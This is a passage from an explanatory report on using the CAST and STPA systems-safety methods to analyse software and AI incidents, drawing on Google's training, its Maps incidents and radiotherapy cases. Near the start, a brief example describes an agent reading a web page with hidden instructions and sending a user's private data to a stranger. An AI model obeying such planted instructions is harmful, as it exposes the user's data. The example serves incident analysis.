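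- Contextual factors are the conditions of use, such as an ambiguous task, an unreliable tool or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor. If the agent mistook the page's text for a legitimate instruction, that would be a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence an investigator needs to test each explanation, including activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. CAST has no such list for AI agents, so an analyst could borrow this one.

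The framework is less useful for analyzing management. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation classification whose top two levels are organizational influences and unsafe supervision, but their own three groups have no direct equivalent. They discuss the sycophancy update as an example of system factors because OpenAI had changed how it trained the model on user feedback. This is correct, but it omits the decision to launch, which OpenAI itself regarded as a mistake. Investigators can add new system factors, but the three groups would not prompt them to ask who approved the release.

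Other frameworks help people count and compare incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe one that records an AI system's goal, the technology it uses and the technical cause of its failure, with each entry marked as known or potential. In another, analysts record whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it occurred. The reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, separates direct causes from contributing factors and includes categories such as human error and overreliance on AI. These frameworks take far less time to use than CAST and make trends easier to spot, but they are unlikely to reveal a missing feedback link between two departments.

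Two proposals stay closer to Leveson's approach. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA and argues that even a developer without a strong safety case would get better material for its risk assessments from STPA than from an unstructured analysis. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to list organizational conditions that researchers have linked to accidents, and treats their presence in AI development as a hazard in itself. An investigator could use that list as prompts for CAST's fourth step, but would still need interviews to establish whether any of the conditions had contributed to a particular incident.

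## What happened when software companies tried it

Google has published more about its use of Leveson's methods than any other software company. It also has advantages that most companies lack, including a large staff of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, and senior managers who want them to use the methods. Slow progress at Google would suggest that there are obstacles besides a lack of money or permission.

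*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) dates Google's first use of STPA to 2020. Google began using CAST later, and *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) reports that the company had applied CAST to major incidents for three years. Google's published accounts of training are therefore about STPA, although its engineers have also used STPA to study past outages.

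### Why Google looked beyond post-mortems

Google's teams have long managed reliability with error budgets. A team can release changes as fast as it likes until its service has failed by an agreed amount, and then it has to stop releasing them. In their USENIX article, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss write that error budgets worked well for simple web services but do not suit privacy breaches or lost data, where no amount is acceptable. They also criticise Google's habit of explaining an outage as a chain of failures, because it leads engineers to look for whatever broke.

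The main example is an outage at Google in 2021. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and cut the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The program received wrong data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system didn't notify anyone of the pending cut. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage.

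Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what is apparently the same outage, with a delay of 30 days. In his version, no engineer was monitoring the signs that the cut was coming. Falzone and Treynor Sloss's account suggests adding an alert, while Holthaus's suggests assigning someone to watch the existing signs. Both accounts are short summaries, and the full internal analysis may have covered both points.

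Treynor Sloss founded site reliability engineering at Google, so the methods had support near the top. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer who had spent 23 years at Microsoft, says in the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that the chance to work on STPA helped draw him to the company. Accounts differ on how far Google has gone. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that its reliability engineers have "embraced" systems theory, but Google's overview page, which links to talks from 2025, uses the word "exploring" for STAMP, and that word fits the training record better.

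### Teaching STPA to software engineers

Google began its STPA training in 2021 with a class of 40 interested employees. Instructors then ran further sessions with existing teaching material, which covered accidents such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Engineers found the stories interesting, but Holthaus sums up their response as "I don't see how it applies to my pure software system".

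The instructors next tried teaching only the control structure, because it can be useful without the rest of STPA. Seven people took the first two-day course and brought seven unrelated systems, so the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful comments. Participants made a good start, but two days were not enough to learn how much to group into one box of the diagram. They also found the course less compelling without the later steps, which use the diagram to find flaws.

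Beginners at the US nuclear regulator had trouble with abstraction too, and software engineers may have an extra reason to struggle with it. They often work with data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between components but not which component controls which. Holthaus contrasts a data-flow diagram of 33 boxes with a four-box control structure from a Google analysis. The four boxes were enough to show that one controller lacked information it needed to make decisions. Drawing that structure required knowing what to leave out, a skill the course had failed to teach.

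Google then built a three-day workshop covering all of STPA. Registration filled up within a few days, but only about half of those registered came, probably because few engineers can spare three days. Those who attended enjoyed it, but "for the most part" they did not try STPA on their own systems. If that means more than half did not, fewer than a quarter of those who registered did so. These were volunteers at a company that was promoting the method, so a company that makes the course compulsory should probably expect an even smaller share of its engineers to use STPA.

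### Shorter lessons and expert help

In response, Google's instructors added an example from a Google system to each step, after the one from outside the company. They also gave more attention to feedback, because they had noticed that software developers usually design the control path carefully but spend little time on the information that comes back. Holthaus reports that examples of missing feedback changed the way many engineers approached design. For instance, they began to ask what would happen if a neighbouring system passed them bad data.

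Because attendance was poor, the instructors wrote 30- and 60-minute tutorials and advertised the workshop at the end of each, hoping that only the most motivated people would sign up. To address the lack of follow-up, they began building a self-paced version of the workshop. Participants watch short recordings and fill in a template for their own system after each one. An STPA expert then helps them finish the analysis. Holthaus hoped this would be less intimidating but gives no figures on whether more people completed an analysis.

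The teaching material had changed considerably by March 2026. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), participants analyse an SRE's decision about whether to return a failing service to its previous version. They start with a diagram that already has one controller and one controlled process, and fill in the names, control actions and feedback. A worked answer shows that even this small example can lead to an organizational cause: the SRE sees the errors but does not act, because the organization values fast development over stopping an incident.

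This approach probably makes it easier to start, and people who use the same template should produce more similar diagrams. However, the template sets the level of abstraction, so participants don't practise choosing it, which had troubled the two-day class. An engineer analysing a real incident would still have to decide which teams to include in the diagram and how many boxes they need.

Much of Google's success seems to have come when an expert worked with the people who knew the system. Theo Klein, who describes himself on the podcast as a former "STPA hater", persuaded one team to give him 90 minutes and led the analysis of its road-closure software himself. Snover says that when analysts ask what a system is supposed to achieve, teams often say nothing. A template could include that question, but a facilitator is better placed to press the team for an answer.

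*STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) gives a rare breakdown of who did the work. Two facilitators and the program's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 person-hours, to analyse a program that selects generative-AI training material for Google's staff. The analysis covered the program's management, not an AI model. They found that divisions were participating unevenly and that the divisions' representatives lacked support. They recommended stronger backing from leaders and better feedback on content. If all three attended every meeting, the facilitators contributed two-thirds of the hours, so the analysis took little time partly because Google already had people who knew the method.

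*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) advises organizations to consider working with a facilitator, and to require a certified practitioner for projects where failure would be serious. Google's experience supports the advice about facilitators but provides no evidence on certification. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), Google's book on running large services, now has a chapter on the methods. The chapter will reach far more engineers than the classes did, but most readers will have to start using the methods on their own, which workshop participants at Google mostly failed to do.

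### Wrong city names on Google Maps

Beyer and colleagues open their chapter on these methods with a 2019 outage in which people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. Barroso's talk walks through a CAST analysis of another Maps incident, which concerned city names. Google had imported a US Census dataset covering all 50 states, and Google Maps began showing names such as "Indianapolis city (balance)" instead of "Indianapolis". (The Census Bureau uses "balance" for what is left of a merged city and county after subtracting the smaller towns that kept their own governments.) The dataset had passed Google's evaluation, and Google learned of the problem from users. Staff corrected some names by hand and rolled the dataset back, and then someone wrote an ordinary root-cause analysis.

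As Barroso presents it, that analysis found two root causes. The first was that the evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names. It led to four action items:

- automate the detection of naming problems
- write instructions for turning on specific checks
- flag special characters such as brackets and slashes
- block the publication of large datasets that contain naming problems

The second root cause was that the import policy did not say how to sample the states. Google's geospatial specialists had chosen states ad hoc and missed those with the wrong names. This led to three more action items:

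- check prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville
- send large differences in city names for manual review
- assemble a team from across the company to review datasets that could affect search in Google Maps

The action items are sensible and would probably stop the same mistake from happening again. They also cover more than software, since the sampling policy and the review team concern how people work.

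### The CAST analysis, controller by controller

Barroso's control structure has two teams at the top, the dataset import team and the engineers. The import team sets the policy that the geospatial specialists follow. The specialists update city names in the Maps database and are supposed to report to the import team on problems with the data and how well the policy is working. The engineers can roll a dataset back. A link for incident response connects the import team and the engineers.

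The import team contributed to the incident by not updating its policy to catch problems confined to a few places. The team reasonably believed the existing policy would detect any problem in the census data, because earlier datasets had been uniform across the country and Google had never imported census data with city information.

The belief explains why nobody worried about sampling, since checking one state is enough to find a fault that affects every state equally. Only six of the 50 states had misnamed cities, so a random sample of five would have missed all six about 51% of the time, and a sample of ten about 24% of the time. Barroso does not say how many states the specialists checked. Requiring them to sample at random would not have reliably caught the fault unless the sample was fairly large.

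The root-cause analysis suggests that specialists should look at prominent cities next time, whereas the finding about the team's belief suggests asking, before each import, how the new data differs from what the policy was written for. That question would also be useful for a dataset of postcodes or road names, where checking Indianapolis might not help.

The engineers contributed by taking a long time to roll back the dataset. They believed it did not need a rollback, were unsure how large the problem was, and shared responsibility for fixing it with the import team. An engineer who had seen a few complaints and assumed the import team was correcting the names would have had little reason to undo an import for the whole country.

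Barroso then identifies a cause that affected all the teams. As datasets grew, three controls became weaker relative to the task: the specialists' evaluation, the evaluation tool and incident response. A checking method that works for a small dataset can be inadequate for a larger one, even if the method itself has not become worse.

### Which findings were new

Comparing the two analyses by subject helps show what CAST added. Some details come from *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025), an earlier version of the talk.

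| Subject | Root-cause analysis | CAST analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tool | Could not detect wrong city names | Same gap, seen as a control that had weakened |
| Import policy | Had no sampling strategy | Import team believed the policy would catch any problem |
| Response | Rollback was quick, but fixes conflicted | Rollback was slow because of mistaken beliefs and unclear responsibility |
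| Change over time | No finding | Controls had not kept up with larger datasets |
| Areas to improve | Evaluation and tooling | Evaluation, tooling and incident response |

CAST's most valuable addition is its finding about the incident response. The root-cause analysis listed the quick rollback as something that had gone well, so its readers would have seen no need to change how engineers decide on a rollback. The CAST analysis instead listed incident response as an area for improvement. Still, the original investigators had noticed that fixes conflicted. They did not make this an action item, and a careful reviewer of the post-mortem might have asked why.

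The finding about the import team explains something the root-cause analysis had already found, and it is useful because it changes the repair. The finding about growth is also new but less specific, since most successful software has to handle more data than its designers expected. The growth finding would help if it led to a rule, such as reviewing the import policy whenever a dataset is much larger than the last one. Barroso's slides name the areas CAST would improve but don't list individual action items, so the two sets of repairs can't be compared one by one.

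Barroso's own verdict is much stronger. He describes root-cause analysis as "technical only" and concerned with symptoms, and in the 2025 version he rates CAST's lessons and recommendations as far better. But "technical only" does not fit his own example, in which the root-cause analysis criticised a policy and proposed a new review team.

The CAST analysis also doesn't go far up the organization. Barroso lists management decisions and safety culture among the causes that people tend to miss when they describe an accident as a chain of events, but his diagram includes nobody above the two teams. He mentions a manager overriding a failed evaluation, but only as a hypothetical case. The published analysis can't show who decided how many people would check the data, or whether anyone wanted the import finished by a certain date. The talk lasted 45 minutes, so the internal analysis may have gone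 further.

The comparison was also far from neutral. Google chose the incident, carried out both analyses and presented the results. Barroso had used Leveson's methods for five years and was recommending them to other engineers. The root-cause analysis was finished first, so the CAST analysis could draw on its findings. As in the nuclear regulator's trial, a second analysis with any method might have found as much. Barroso doesn't say how many hours either analysis took, and Google has not published how often CAST added little to a post-mortem during its three years of use. A fairer test would give two teams, one using each method, the same evidence and the same amount of time.

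### One analyst, two versions

The two versions of Barroso's talk also roughly indicate how stable a CAST analysis is. Their slides, dated exactly a year apart, cover the same incident and share several findings, including the assumption that data would be uniform, the spread of responsibility between teams, and the three weakened controls.

The 2025 diagram has program managers where the 2026 one has the dataset import team, though this may only be a change of name. The 2025 diagram also has a separate box for the software that updates the database, which the 2026 one lacks. The 2025 version explains that the evaluators thought the updates were correct because they had no check that would have revealed an error. The 2026 version does not separately describe what the specialists believed, even though they had passed the dataset.

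The change in the engineers' beliefs matters more. In 2025, they thought a rollback might take a long time and that program managers would quickly correct the names by hand. In 2026, they thought the dataset didn't need a rollback. The first explanation suggests making rollbacks faster, or at least telling engineers how long one will take. The second suggests giving them better information about how many cities are affected.

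One organizational finding disappeared altogether. The 2025 version reports that program managers had received only cursory feedback, through earlier root-cause analyses, about teams that had not met the import policies. This suggests that Google's post-mortems were a weak feedback channel, which would be worth fixing regardless of what happened to the city names.

Barroso may have simplified the analysis for a new audience or learned more during the year, so the differences don't prove that he was inconsistent. Slides are also a poor substitute for a full report. But a company would have had somewhat different priorities depending on which version it acted on, even though the same person had analysed the same incident both times.

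### Other software companies

Google engineers have also applied CAST to an incident outside the company. *A Foot in the Backdoor* (Bondi, Barroso and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2024 attack in which someone hid a backdoor in xz utils, a compression package used in many versions of Linux. The attack relied partly on pressuring the volunteers who maintain the software. According to the *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025), the analysis modelled this pressure as control loops and suggested that standards from Linux distributors such as Debian could protect contributors from bullying. John Thomas of MIT was one of the researchers, so the study does not show what a company could do without outside experts.

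Red Hat is a weaker case because its article describes CAST as "tested by practice" but contains no analysis of a real outage, at Red Hat or anywhere else. It is evidence that one experienced engineer found the method promising. The engineer's summary describes the hazard as "the original change" that led to the loss, whereas Leveson uses "hazard" to mean a system state, such as Google Maps showing wrong names. Someone who followed the article literally would record the census import as the hazard, which comes close to choosing a root cause before drawing the control structure.

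Codethink, a British software company, has used the methods as well as recommended them. In Codethink's *My experience of the MIT STAMP workshop 2020*, an employee mentions work with MIT on the Apollo self-driving platform and an STPA of medical devices that run Linux. Both are closer to the physical systems for which Leveson developed her methods than to a chatbot or a search service. The employee also noticed Amazon Web Services and Netflix "taking interest" in STPA for software, but that was in 2020 and doesn't show that either company completed an analysis.

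People can be interested in CAST for a long time without using it. A software engineer writing in Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020) had read Leveson's book and a couple of papers and attended the same MIT workshop, but had never used STPA or CAST. In the 2025 workshop programme, all the talks listed by title under "Internet" came from Google. The CAST talks from other organizations dealt with airlines, helicopters, radiation therapy and AI incidents. In the AI talk, Walsh and Schulker reported applying CAST, as outsiders, to nearly 100 recorded incidents.

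As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a CAST analysis of a failure in one of its own models. That includes Google, whose published examples concern maps, computing quotas and staff training.

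## Shortened analyses and what they leave out

On Google's podcast, Theo Klein says the company's engineers usually do only about 20% of an STPA, mostly because they have found so much by then. A company could shorten CAST the same way, by analysing only part of the control structure. It could also start from a structure that someone else had prepared, give its analysts templates to fill in, reuse an earlier STPA, or do full CAST for only a few incidents. Each option saves a different kind of work, so each loses something different.

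### Seven flaws in 27 hours

Klein's main example is a program that tells Google Maps which roads are closed. An outside supplier sends a file listing every current closure. The program compares each new file with the previous one, adds new closures and deletes any no longer listed. Everyone who reviewed the design had approved it, and nobody had built the system yet.

Klein and colleagues defined the hazard as Google Maps being out of step with the supplier's list, then asked how the program could fail to add a closure that belonged on the map. Their slides follow three files:

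1. The first file lists I-95 and 14th Street, and both closures are on the map.
2. The second file adds 25th Street. The program notices and sends an instruction to close it on the map, but the instruction fails.
3. The third file drops I-95 and still lists 25th Street. The program deletes the I-95 closure. It does nothing about 25th Street, which is in both the second and third files.

The program never retries a failed instruction, so Google Maps could send drivers into a parade that the company had known about for months. The flaw is in the program's process model, which treats the previous file as a record of what is on the map, when the file records only what the supplier sent. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, which is slightly overstated, since an instruction has to fail first. But engineers expect some instructions to fail, and this design had no way to recover. The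 revised design appears to give the program feedback from the map, so a missing closure would show up as a difference the next time a file arrived.

The team found about three gaps in the first 90 minutes, and the developers asked for another session. Five engineers eventually analysed roughly 20% of the control structure and found seven flaws in about 27 hours of combined work (26 in the later talk by Klein and colleagues). That total includes the repairs, which were quick because the engineers only had to rewrite a design document. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the same problems after launch would have taken months.

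These figures are impressive for so little work, but they don't show that 20% was the right place to stop. If all five engineers attended the first session, it took 7.5 hours of their combined time. The other 19.5 hours covered both finding four more flaws and repairing all seven, so we can't tell whether new flaws were becoming harder to find or how many remained in the rest of the structure.

Google's reason for stopping early is mainly commercial. Jeffrey Snover says on the podcast that MIT's version of STPA suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers must address every problem, and that this "doesn't really work for our world". Klein's team also avoids estimating probabilities, because it seldom has enough data. It ranks problems by the number of ways each could happen and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. The number of ways is a poor substitute for likelihood,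 since one common fault can do more harm than ten rare ones, but engineers can judge the cost of prevention fairly well.

### Why an accident investigation is harder to shorten

A design reviewer can stop at any point and still use what they have found. Each of the seven flaws was worth fixing whatever else the engineers might have found. A CAST analyst, however, has a particular loss to explain, so if they examine only 20% of the structure, that 20% has to include the parts that explain the loss. An incomplete explanation can also do harm, because managers who receive a plausible cause and a fix may consider the matter closed.

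Evidence is also easier to get in a design review. The road-closure team had the design document and the people who wrote it, whereas an accident investigator depends on interviews. A design review can also wait until people are free. Ram and Holthaus fitted their small STPA around other work by meeting for about an hour a week over four months. If an incident investigation took that long, witnesses would have forgotten much of what they believed at the time.

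If Google had launched the original design and sent drivers into the parade, a shortened CAST analysis would probably have found the fault in the file comparison within an afternoon. It might not have covered why every reviewer approved the design. The engineers who did the STPA could fix the program without asking that question, but the answer matters for the next design as well as this one.

Another way to shorten an STPA is to draw the whole control structure but follow up only the unsafe actions that could lead to the most serious losses. Simon Mylius recommends this for AI developers in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. This approach is safer than leaving out part of the structure, because every controller stays on the diagram. It would save little time in CAST because the analyst already starts from one loss.

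### Keeping only the lowest control loop

The incident with wrong city names on Google Maps provides a rough test of what a partial CAST analysis would leave out. In Barroso's control structure, the lowest loop contains the geospatial specialists and the database they update, and the dataset import team and the engineers are above it. The table shows which of the published findings an analyst would still have reached after drawing only part of the diagram.

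| Finding | Specialists and database only | With the import team | With the engineers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluation tool could not detect wrong names | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The import team believed its policy would catch any problem | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The engineers believed the dataset did not need a rollback | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| The two teams shared responsibility for the repair | Lost | Lost | Kept |
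| Three controls had weakened as datasets grew | At most two visible | At most two visible | Kept |

An analyst who examined only the lowest loop would learn that the tool had a gap and that the specialists had checked the wrong states. Google had already found both in its ordinary root-cause analysis, and had also criticised the import policy, so this version of CAST would have taken extra time and found less. The analyst might also notice that the tool and the specialists' checks both suited smaller datasets, but would probably treat these as two separate weaknesses. The pattern is clearer once the analyst sees the same problem in incident response.

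Following the chain of command upwards isn't enough either. It leads from the specialists to the import team but misses the engineers, whom the findings about the slow rollback concern. An analyst with little time would probably do better to list everyone who could have prevented the incident or ended it sooner, and ask each two or three questions, than to study one control loop thoroughly.

In *Radiotherapy Application of Causal Analysis Based On Systems Theory (CAST)*, Wong, Leveson and Pawlicki (2021) analysed a child's poor radiotherapy treatment. They traced contributions to technology suppliers, management, and regulatory and advisory bodies, and found four systemic factors, including communication and economics. An analysis of frontline staff alone would have left out all of these contributors. However, Wong et al. judged CAST harder than root-cause analysis for anyone without a safety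 background, and one of the two people who did the analysis was a CAST expert.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) advises hospitals to fit the scope of an analysis to their resources, since most radiotherapy incidents do patients little or no harm. Wong and Pawlicki cite a CAST study of electronic medical records that covered only two levels, both close to the front line, and still produced important insights. In their own abbreviated example, staff aim a radiation beam 10 centimetres from the intended place. They explain what the therapists believed and note that an ambulance crew had brought in another urgent patient without warning them, but they could readily identify only one systemic factor, a lack of money for staff and equipment. They made up some of the details to illustrate the method, so the example isn't a test of CAST, but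 it does show that the search for systemic factors suffers first when analysts cut the work short.

### Starting from a prepared control structure

Hospitals had less time for an analysis than most technology companies would allow. Wong and Pawlicki report in *Implementing CAST in Health Care* that a root-cause analysis takes 20 to 90 person-hours, and that staff have little time for training and usually no engineering background. Even 90 hours is less than the invented 124-hour budget for the chatbot incident. Lawrence Wong, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to fit CAST within these limits by preparing much of the analysis in advance.

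He drew a control structure for radiotherapy with 39 controllers and roughly 100 control actions and 100 feedback links, divided into eight views. One view covers society, another the hospital as an organization, and others the details of treatment. He also listed five losses and five hazards, and prepared reference responsibilities for the controllers and example cases that illustrate systemic factors. Analysts choose the views that fit their incident and edit them.

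Wong and Pawlicki demonstrate this with the case of a six-year-old who had a thigh tumour. The treatment planner should have combined an MRI scan with the CT scan to outline the tumour. This wasn't done, and the treated area was 30% larger than necessary, which increased the child's risk of stunted growth and infertility. The analysis used three of the eight views. Wong and Pawlicki describe the changes to the planning view as "mostly deletion", which is much easier for a beginner than thinking of every controller unaided.

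In the most interesting change, the radiation oncologist's single box in the prepared view became two in the version for this incident, one for the child's usual doctor and one for a doctor who was covering. The diagram apparently shows the need for the MRI scan as something these two had to communicate. An analyst who only deleted boxes would have had nowhere to record a problem between the two doctors. A company that prepares a control structure for its releases should therefore tell analysts to split and add boxes, as well as delete those they don't need.

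Wong and Pawlicki write in their review that analysts can skip the diagram if they understand the system well and have another effective way to document how it behaves. Skipping it is risky for software teams, because engineers may know their service thoroughly but have only a vague idea of who sees users' complaints. Drawing the arrows is one of the few steps that would make them notice this gap.

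### Filling in templates

A template can also save time writing questions. In Wong's version, analysts insert the name of a controller and a control action into a standard question. For the chatbot incident, this would give "How did the release committee choose to leave the update in place?" and "What did the committee understand about the harm to users at that time?" Wong and Pawlicki's review adds a question about what other information would have changed the decision. For the committee, this would be the users' reports, so the question leads analysts to the missing feedback link.

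Another template helps analysts design repairs. They first write down what must be true, without saying how to achieve it. In the child's case, the planner must know at the start whether to include the MRI scan. Analysts then mark this requirement on the control structure and look for places to enforce it. Wong and Pawlicki suggest a prescription form that requires a reason for leaving out the scan, with a monthly audit of those reasons. They also suggest planning from MRI alone, which would remove the need to combine scans. An analyst who went directly from cause to repair might just have told planners to be more careful.

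*Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson and two colleagues, reports the finished project. Its evaluation is the closest thing to a test of a faster CAST. Wong trained a hospital safety team, which then analysed an incident without a safety expert to guide it. The team explained why frontline staff had acted unsafely and why the department's managers had made unsafe decisions. It needed less time and training than other beginners who had used CAST without Wong's materials, and Wong judged its analysis at least as good as theirs.

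This result is promising, but it comes from one team, and the person who judged the work had also designed the materials. The abstract doesn't include how much time the team saved. The team received all seven of Wong's improvements together, so we can't tell whether the prepared structure, the question templates or the training made the difference. Team members were about as confident in their ability to analyse incidents as the people they were compared with, which Wong took as a sign that the training needed revision.

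Templates can also make a thin analysis look complete. Wong and Pawlicki's review summarises a CAST analysis of a radiotherapy incident that is probably the one from this evaluation. Therapists had positioned a patient using the wrong reference image, which the software had loaded by default. The analysis covers the therapists, the treatment planner, the department's managers and the equipment manufacturers, and found that similar incidents had happened at other centres in the same organization without much discussion. But in the summary table's row for mistaken beliefs, the entries for the managers and manufacturers both read "Not described". Some detail may have been lost in the summary. A company could avoid this ambiguity by having analysts write either "asked, nothing found" or "not asked" in such cells.

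### When everyone misses the same controller

Wong wanted his materials to make CAST more consistent as well as faster. They probably do make it more consistent, since two analysts who start from the same 39 controllers will produce more similar diagrams than two who start from scratch. The evaluation can't confirm this because it had only one team. Even if several teams had agreed, it might have been because they all left out the same things.

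Suppose ten controllers matter to an incident and a prepared control structure includes eight of them. Two analysts who accept it will agree completely and both miss the other two. If they instead draw their own diagrams, and each has an independent 80% chance of including any given controller, each will find eight on average, but not always the same eight. About 80% of one analyst's controllers will also appear on the other's diagram, and together they will find an average of 96% of the total, compared with 80% using the prepared structure. Real analysts are never fully independent, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but a study that measured only agreement would still make the worse method look better. In the controlled studies, CAST users agreed with one another more than users of the other methods did, but came no closer to the expert's answer.

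As a precaution, before anyone opens the prepared control structure, each analyst can spend ten minutes listing who could have prevented the incident or ended it sooner. The analysts then compare their lists with the structure and investigate any name missing from it. Whoever maintains the structure should then add the controllers that turned out to matter, so that the next analysis starts from a better structure. Without these updates, the structure would become more misleading with every reorganization, and analysts who had never drawn one themselves might not notice.

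### Reusing an earlier STPA

An AI developer that had already done an STPA would have a control structure specific to its own system. Mylius proposes that after a serious incident, the company could use this structure and the STPA's list of unsafe control actions to launch a CAST investigation "rapidly". He also expects many parts of an STPA to be reusable across products, which would spread the effort. He suggests that developers could agree on common definitions, system boundaries and control actions through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Nobody has tested the proposal at an AI company.

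Reusing an existing STPA is a sound idea, but it saves time only on the work that CAST and STPA share. In the invented budget for the chatbot incident, modelling took 64 hours and interviews took 60. If an existing STPA halved the modelling, the total would fall from 124 hours to 92. If it eliminated the modelling, the interviews would still take 60 hours, because a diagram drawn before launch can't show what the release committee believed on the third day.

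The old diagram may also be wrong about the part of the system involved in the incident, because the incident would probably not have happened if the STPA had covered its cause and the company had acted on it. Analysts should therefore start by comparing the incident with the earlier analysis. If the STPA described this scenario, they need to find out why nobody prevented it. If it listed the unsafe action but not this reason for it, the diagram is probably usable. If the relevant controller or feedback link is missing from the diagram, they should suspect the rest of it and redraw at least the area around the gap.

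The STPA may also be out of date, since a company that changes its product every few weeks may have reorganized its teams or approval process in the meantime. Checking an existing diagram is quicker than drawing a new one, but only helps if people do check it. A large technical model could also contain little about managers. For example, an STPA of how a chatbot filters dangerous requests might include every filter and monitor but nobody who decides when to withdraw an update.

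Faster investigations alone would not justify the effort of an STPA. Mylius cites a 2021 account of a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If part-time meant half their hours, that is about five months of one person's work, far more than any plausible saving on one CAST analysis. The main benefit was the defects the engineers found. According to the account, doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though this is the pilot's own estimate. A company that already has an STPA should reuse it, but one that only wants quicker investigations could build a library by keeping the control structure from each CAST analysis.

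### Full analyses for a few incidents

Organizations save the most effort by not fully analyzing most incidents. Health care already has short methods for these incidents. The method in *Concise Incident Analysis Tool* (Pham and Hoffman, 2013) begins with case selection.

A hypothetical company has 40 incidents a quarter, and a full CAST analysis takes 60 hours, which is within the range that hospitals report for root-cause analysis. Analysing every incident in full would take 40 × 60 = 2,400 hours, or the working time of four or five people. If the company instead did four full analyses and spent eight hours on each of the other 36 incidents, the total would be (4 × 60) + (36 × 8) = 528 hours, about one person's time.

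The total depends on how many short analyses become full ones. If the first eight hours count towards the full 60, each escalation adds 52 hours, so three would bring the total to 684 hours and twelve to 1,152. The company should keep some time in reserve, because analysts who know there is no time for another full analysis may avoid finding a reason for one.

Eight hours is enough time for more than a second look at the software. An analyst could spend one hour checking the post-mortem's timeline and another listing everyone who could have prevented or ended the incident. Four half-hour interviews would take four hours, counting both the analyst's and the interviewees' time, which leaves two hours for writing up. At least two of the interviews should be with people outside the team that caused or repaired the fault, since the post-mortem will already contain that team's account. In the chatbot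 example, interviews with someone in product management and a member of the release committee would probably have been enough to show that neither department told the other about the complaints.

### When to turn a short analysis into a full one

Investigators often decide to leave someone out early, before they know whether that person matters. *Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (2026) describes a hospital's original investigation of an incident involving a test for the hormone cortisol. The group responsible for medical quality declined to investigate the doctors' role because no doctor appeared to have been involved. The hospital changed its record system to flag results outside the normal range for morning tests, whatever time the test was done, and added a note telling staff to interpret tests at other times differently. Cortisol normally falls during the day, so an abnormally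 high afternoon result could still look normal unless someone read the note and acted on it. The presenters still consider the investigation above average for health care and credit it for recommending a technical change.

A company could use the following rules to decide when eight hours are not enough. They come from reasoning about published cases, and nobody has tested them. An incident should get a full analysis if any of these is true:

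- The harm was severe, or would have been without luck.
- Someone had information that could have prevented or shortened the incident, but it did not reach a person who could act, or that person had a reason to ignore it.
- Two teams each thought the other was responsible, or made conflicting repairs.
- The analyst cannot explain a decision by someone who could have stopped the incident, or has left that person out without asking them anything.
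- An earlier repair should have prevented the incident.
- The same controller or missing feedback link has appeared in another recent analysis, even if the technical fault was different.

The chatbot incident meets the second rule because users had reported the harm. Google's incident with city names meets the third because the ordinary root-cause analysis had noted conflicting fixes. But it's easy to write rules that fit cases whose answers are already known. The rules might also escalate too many incidents, because in most large organizations someone will have known something relevant beforehand. If they do, the company could require evidence that the information would have changed a decision.

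Someone outside the affected department should apply the rules, because managers have little reason to order a long investigation of their own decisions. If more incidents qualify than the company can analyse at once, it should do the interviews within days and the modelling later, because people's memories of what they believed at the time will change once they have read the post-mortem.

One of the four full analyses each quarter should go to an incident chosen at random from those that met none of the rules for a full analysis. A different analyst should do it without seeing the eight-hour version. If these analysts keep finding organizational causes that the short analyses missed, the rules are too weak or eight hours is too little. One incident a quarter is a small sample, so it would take a couple of years to learn much. In their review, Wong and Pawlicki call for a more ambitious experiment,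 with several trained teams, equal access to the facts, and a record of how much each team learned for its effort.

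## Tests of software and language models as aids to analysts

Software can do part of the work that templates and prepared control structures leave to the analyst. Some programs store an analysis and check it for gaps, some use a language model to draft parts of it, and others extract causes from written incident reports. Most published tests of these programs concern STPA. Only one appears to have used a language model for every step of CAST, and none appears to report how many hours the software saved.

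### Software that stores and checks an analysis

Engineers often keep an STPA in Word or Excel, where they can easily lose track of which requirement came from which hazard. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a free alternative in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Their program stores each loss, hazard and unsafe control action as a separate record linked to the others, and it reads control structures from a common drawing tool. By their count, even a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios.

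A program like this could also help with CAST by listing every control action that has no feedback and every controller whose beliefs the analyst has left blank. But it can only check what someone has entered. In the chatbot example, Analyst A could fill in every field for all four boxes and pass every check, because nothing in the records would indicate that a release committee existed.

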